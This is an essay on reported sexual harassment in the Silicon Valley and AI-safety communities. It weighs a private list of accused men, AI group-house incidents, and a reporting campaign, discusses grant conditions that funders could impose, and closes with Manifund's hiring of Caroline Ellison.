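In September 2026 the New York Post reported that women in Silicon Valley were circulating a spreadsheet of men they accused of sexual misconduct. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *Private List Warns Woman of "Over a Hundred" Allegedly Predatory Men* (2026), the list names more than 100 men, including prominent investors, and describes alleged drugging, assault and rape. One woman said she learned of it only because she had started asking around, and was then asked to add her own account. Another feared that every investor in town would blacklist her if she sought justice and lost. According to Tech Times UK's *Female Tech Workers Warn Each Other* (2026), nobody has independently verified the claims.

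A list like this can connect complaints from women who have never met and whose employers would never share information with each other. The people named on it cannot get it taken down by threatening a single publisher. Even an unproven warning may be useful to a founder about to spend an evening at an investor's house.

But the list's secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct. A man who shares a name with someone on the list may lose investors without learning why. Two entries that seem to confirm each other may describe the same incident, one written by the woman involved and the other by a friend she told. Whoever keeps the list could reduce these errors by dating each account, recording whether it is first-hand, and removing entries that turn out to be wrong. Even then, the list would be much better suited to private decisions, such as whether to accept an invitation, than to decisions about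 whether to refuse someone a job or a grant.

### Group houses and private parties

The list concerns the technology industry in general, as does a New York Times investigation of AI group houses published the same month. According to Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026), the New York Times spoke to over 20 people who work in AI and examined court and police files. It identified at least ten such houses in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that some had become sites of alleged harassment and rape.

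One of the best known is AGI House in Hillsborough, where some residents paid up to $10,000 a month for a room. According to a police report, a woman climbed over a gate to get away from a resident who had kept pressing her for sex after she refused. An AI founder has also said publicly that a member of an earlier house, Genesis, raped her. She reported it to the police in 2021, and the case was still under investigation.

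Police logged 37 incidents at AGI House from 2022 onwards. At least 17 related to complaints about large parties and events, and others were requests to check on somebody's welfare. Citing the total without that breakdown in an article about sexual assault misleads readers.

These houses attract mainly start-up founders and engineers, so the reports are evidence about the wider AI industry. Counting them as EA or AI-safety cases would exaggerate what is known about misconduct in those communities. The conditions resemble those at EA group houses, though, because people go to both to look for jobs, investors and co-founders. A young safety researcher in the Bay Area may well attend the same parties.

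In November, Sibarium (2026) reported in *'Horrifying': Meet the Anthropic Researcher Behind Silicon Valley's 'Consensual Non-Consent' Orgies* on private sex parties at which guests agree in advance that others may ignore a "no", but can stop an encounter with a safe word. Sibarium wrote that the parties attracted a disproportionate number of employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, that some women felt they had to attend to advance their careers, and that one woman alleged someone had sexually assaulted her at one of the parties. An organiser who works at Anthropic did not respond to the reporter, and Anthropic said it does not comment on individual employees.

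Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026) replied that the article offered no evidence that anyone at an AI company had pressured women to attend. It argued that the claim about careers made gossip about unusual but consensual sex look like serious news.

The criticism of the evidence is largely right. Sibarium's main example of professional pressure was a remark by an independent AI researcher, who runs neither company and said he thought more highly of AI-safety experts if he learned they went to the parties. But pressure does not have to come from an employer. If someone who recommends people for jobs or grants says he gives credit for attending a sex party, a newcomer has reason to worry about staying away. Employers and grantmakers can deal with this without investigating anyone's private life, by forbidding assessors to count attendance at private social events for or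 against an applicant. The alleged assault is a separate matter, which the police could investigate whether or not anyone's career was involved.

### What people who reported harassment found helpful

Corbett and colleagues studied what people who had experienced harassment thought their employers had done well. The study appeared in July 2026, but they recruited its 30 participants between October 2019 and July 2020, through advertisements on Craigslist and Nextdoor. All but one lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most worked in service jobs, and only a few worked in technology or for non-profits. Seventeen of the 30 had told somebody at work about the harassment.

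Participants valued leaders who said clearly, before anything had happened, that they would not tolerate harassment. They were less impressed by formal training. Thirteen were frustrated by courses that seemed designed to satisfy the law, while eight described training they considered effective. CEA's investigator recommended training after Lorenz's case, and these interviews suggest that its effectiveness depends largely on who delivers it and whether staff believe leaders are serious.

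Some of the 30 people wanted to be able to report harassment to someone independent. One man kept quiet because he lived from one pay packet to the next and expected to be put on leave if he spoke up. A woman on a political campaign felt safer because she could choose between local and national staff, a union and an outside firm. Only five people stressed this need, so the recommendation is based on a small number of people. But it makes obvious sense in a small organisation where the director is both the accused and the person who receives complaints.

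Participants also wanted the person hearing the complaint to acknowledge what had happened and then act. A barista was "elated" when the manager banned a customer who had harassed her. When another worker reported someone, her employer separated the two by transferring her to a site 30 minutes away. One participant found sympathy without action condescending. Of the 17 who reported, nine received an apology from a manager, human resources or the person responsible.

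An employer can also do harm by saying nothing after a case. A paramedic described a colleague who reported that a co-worker had raped her. Her supervisor did nothing, and the chief executive eventually dismissed the man. Management never explained the matter to staff, and many of them then turned on the woman. An employer can keep private details confidential and still tell staff that it has upheld a complaint and will not tolerate retaliation.

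The study shows what made people feel supported, not what reduces harassment. Its participants had volunteered for a paid interview and relied on memory. Their jobs were very different from a research post at an AI-safety organisation, although both involve dependence on one employer and fear of losing an income. Corbett and colleagues also warn of earlier research on film and television, where workers faced retaliation after their employers encouraged them to come forward. Inviting reports without protecting the people who make them can leave those people worse off.

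### The campaign

On 25 October 2026 Lorenz, Sarah Gokhale and a third colleague began collecting reports of sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination. They are most interested in reports from AI safety but also accept them from the rest of EA. Gokhale runs events at Coefficient Giving and used to work at CEA. She says she left CEA because it handled Lorenz's case so badly. The third organiser, a doctoral student in biosecurity, had supported Lorenz through her complaint.

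To make a report, a person fills in a form and then has a 30-minute call with whichever of the three organisers they choose. They must identify themselves to that organiser but can stay anonymous to the other two. The organisers accept first-hand accounts, and second-hand ones if the reporter witnessed the incident or has evidence of it. They share nothing without the reporter's permission, which might, for example, allow them to name an organisation in private discussions but not in a public post. The only exception is that they would warn someone whose safety was under imminent threat.

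This improves on a spreadsheet because the organisers know who made each report, and each reporter decides how widely it is shared. Lorenz writes that every report will come from "a verified source", but the verification covers only the person's identity, not whether the incident happened as described. The call for reports also sets out no step for hearing from the accused. These would be serious defects if the organisers meant to punish individuals, but they matter less for the stated aim of producing recommendations on policies, conflicts of interest, support for complainants, and standards at events and shared offices.

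The reports will not show how common harassment is, because people with bad experiences have the most reason to respond. But the reports could still show weaknesses that several organisations share. If ten people at ten employers say they could only complain to a friend of the accused, a funder can see that something is wrong without knowing the rate of harassment.

The organisers' own connections could affect who comes forward. Gokhale's job may make Coefficient Giving more willing to listen, but someone at one of its grantees might hesitate to tell her about a problem that could cost their employer its funding. Letting people choose whom to speak to solves most of this. The organisers say they are acting independently of their employers and have no funding for the project. They hope to find one or two more people to take calls.

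They plan to draft an open letter for professionals to sign, and to ask Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others to require the organisations they fund to meet minimum standards. By early December the campaign was six weeks old, too new to judge by its results.

### What a funder could require

The organisers admit that they don't have full details of each funder's existing standards, though they were disappointed by what they knew. Each funder could answer them most simply by setting out any terms its grant agreements contain on harassment, complaints and retaliation.

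A grant agreement gives a funder more leverage than any code of conduct. The funder can withhold the money until an applicant meets a standard, or pay in instalments and stop if the grantee breaks its promises. According to Jacobin, Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025, including nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety. Few non-profit organisations in the field could ignore a condition on that money. Conditions could also protect people whom employment law covers poorly, such as fellowship participants or visitors to a shared office.

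Suppose a funder offers $600,000 over two years to a research group with eight staff. The funder could release the first half once the group has named somebody outside its management to take complaints about the director. Before paying the rest, it could ask the staff in a short confidential survey whether they know who that person is and would trust them. The survey would cost little, and it would guard against the most likely failure, where the group copies another organisation's policy and forgets about it. CEA already had a policy requiring managers to act on suspected harassment when Riley circulated his document.

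| Condition | How a grantee could comply only on paper | What the funder could check |
|---|---|---|
| A written harassment policy | Copy one and never mention it again | Whether staff know how to complain |
| An independent contact | Appoint a close friend of the director | The contact's personal and financial ties |
| An outside investigation when a leader is involved | Let the leader choose the investigator and frame the question | Whether the board appointed the investigator |
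| No retaliation | Quietly let the complainant's contract expire | The reasons for ending it |
| A yearly report on complaints | Discourage people from making any | How the organisation dealt with each complaint |

Conditions could also backfire. If a director believes that reporting a complaint will endanger next year's grant, the safest course is to keep it quiet. Staff may keep quiet too, since a complaint could lead to seven colleagues losing their jobs. The funder would do better to promise that an honest report will not count against a grantee, and to penalize only those who hide complaints or punish the people who make them. It could also pay for an outside investigation from a separate budget, because a group of eight may otherwise have to choose between paying a law firm and paying a researcher.

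Small organisations have a reasonable objection to paperwork. A two-person organisation doesn't need a 20-page policy, and a new group might lose months of work to requirements designed for a charity with 60 staff. Several funders could meet this objection by agreeing on one short standard and paying for an outside contact shared by all their small grantees.

Deciding who would hold the funders to account is harder. Grantmakers have friends, partners and former colleagues at the organisations they support, and a complaint may be about the grantmaker. Jacobin argues that EA money increasingly circulates within a small community. Its argument leaves out some large exceptions. By its own figures, Coefficient Giving also spent about $150 million on global health and development in 2025. But the closer the ties between funders and grantees, the less a grantee's employee can rely on the funder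 to be impartial. Funders should therefore accept the same rules they impose, and let someone outside the organisation hear complaints about their staff.

Even a well-designed grant condition would not bind the companies and houses in most of that autumn's headlines, because Anthropic, OpenAI and the start-up founders sharing a mansion do not depend on charitable grants.

### Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison

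Funders who set standards for others will have their own decisions examined, as Manifund did when it hired Ellison. The case concerns fraud rather than harassment, but handling it well requires the same qualities a funder would need to enforce conditions, including openness and the ability to keep personal loyalty out of decisions.

Austin Chen gave several reasons for the appointment. He had enjoyed Ellison's writing and invited her to Manifest in 2026, where she came to his booth and asked about working for Manifund. He felt indebted to FTX's Future Fund, which had funded his previous company, Manifold, early on and paid for the retreat that drew him into EA. He also said that Manifund needed capable people, and that Ellison had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

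One reader replied that most of these were personal reasons, and asked whether Chen had advertised the job or considered anybody else. Another predicted that the appointment would harm the reputation of other EA organisations as well as Manifund's. The first criticism is stronger. The accounting tool is evidence of competence, but a grantmaker who feels indebted to FTX should ask a colleague who doesn't to judge how much that debt should count. An open competition would have helped Ellison too, because Manifund could have said that she had beaten other candidates.

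Ellison explained that she had not wanted a public announcement during a work trial that might have ended after a month. This is a sympathetic reason for using a pseudonym at first. But the trial became a full-time job on 10 August, and Manifund did not tell its users who she was until 11 September. In his announcement with Carol, Chen apologised for the deception but defended the use of a pseudonym as fairly common for famous people. He invited sceptics to inspect Manifund's code, data and finances, which is more than most funders offer. That offer would have been more useful to donors in August, when they did not yet know that Ellison worked there.
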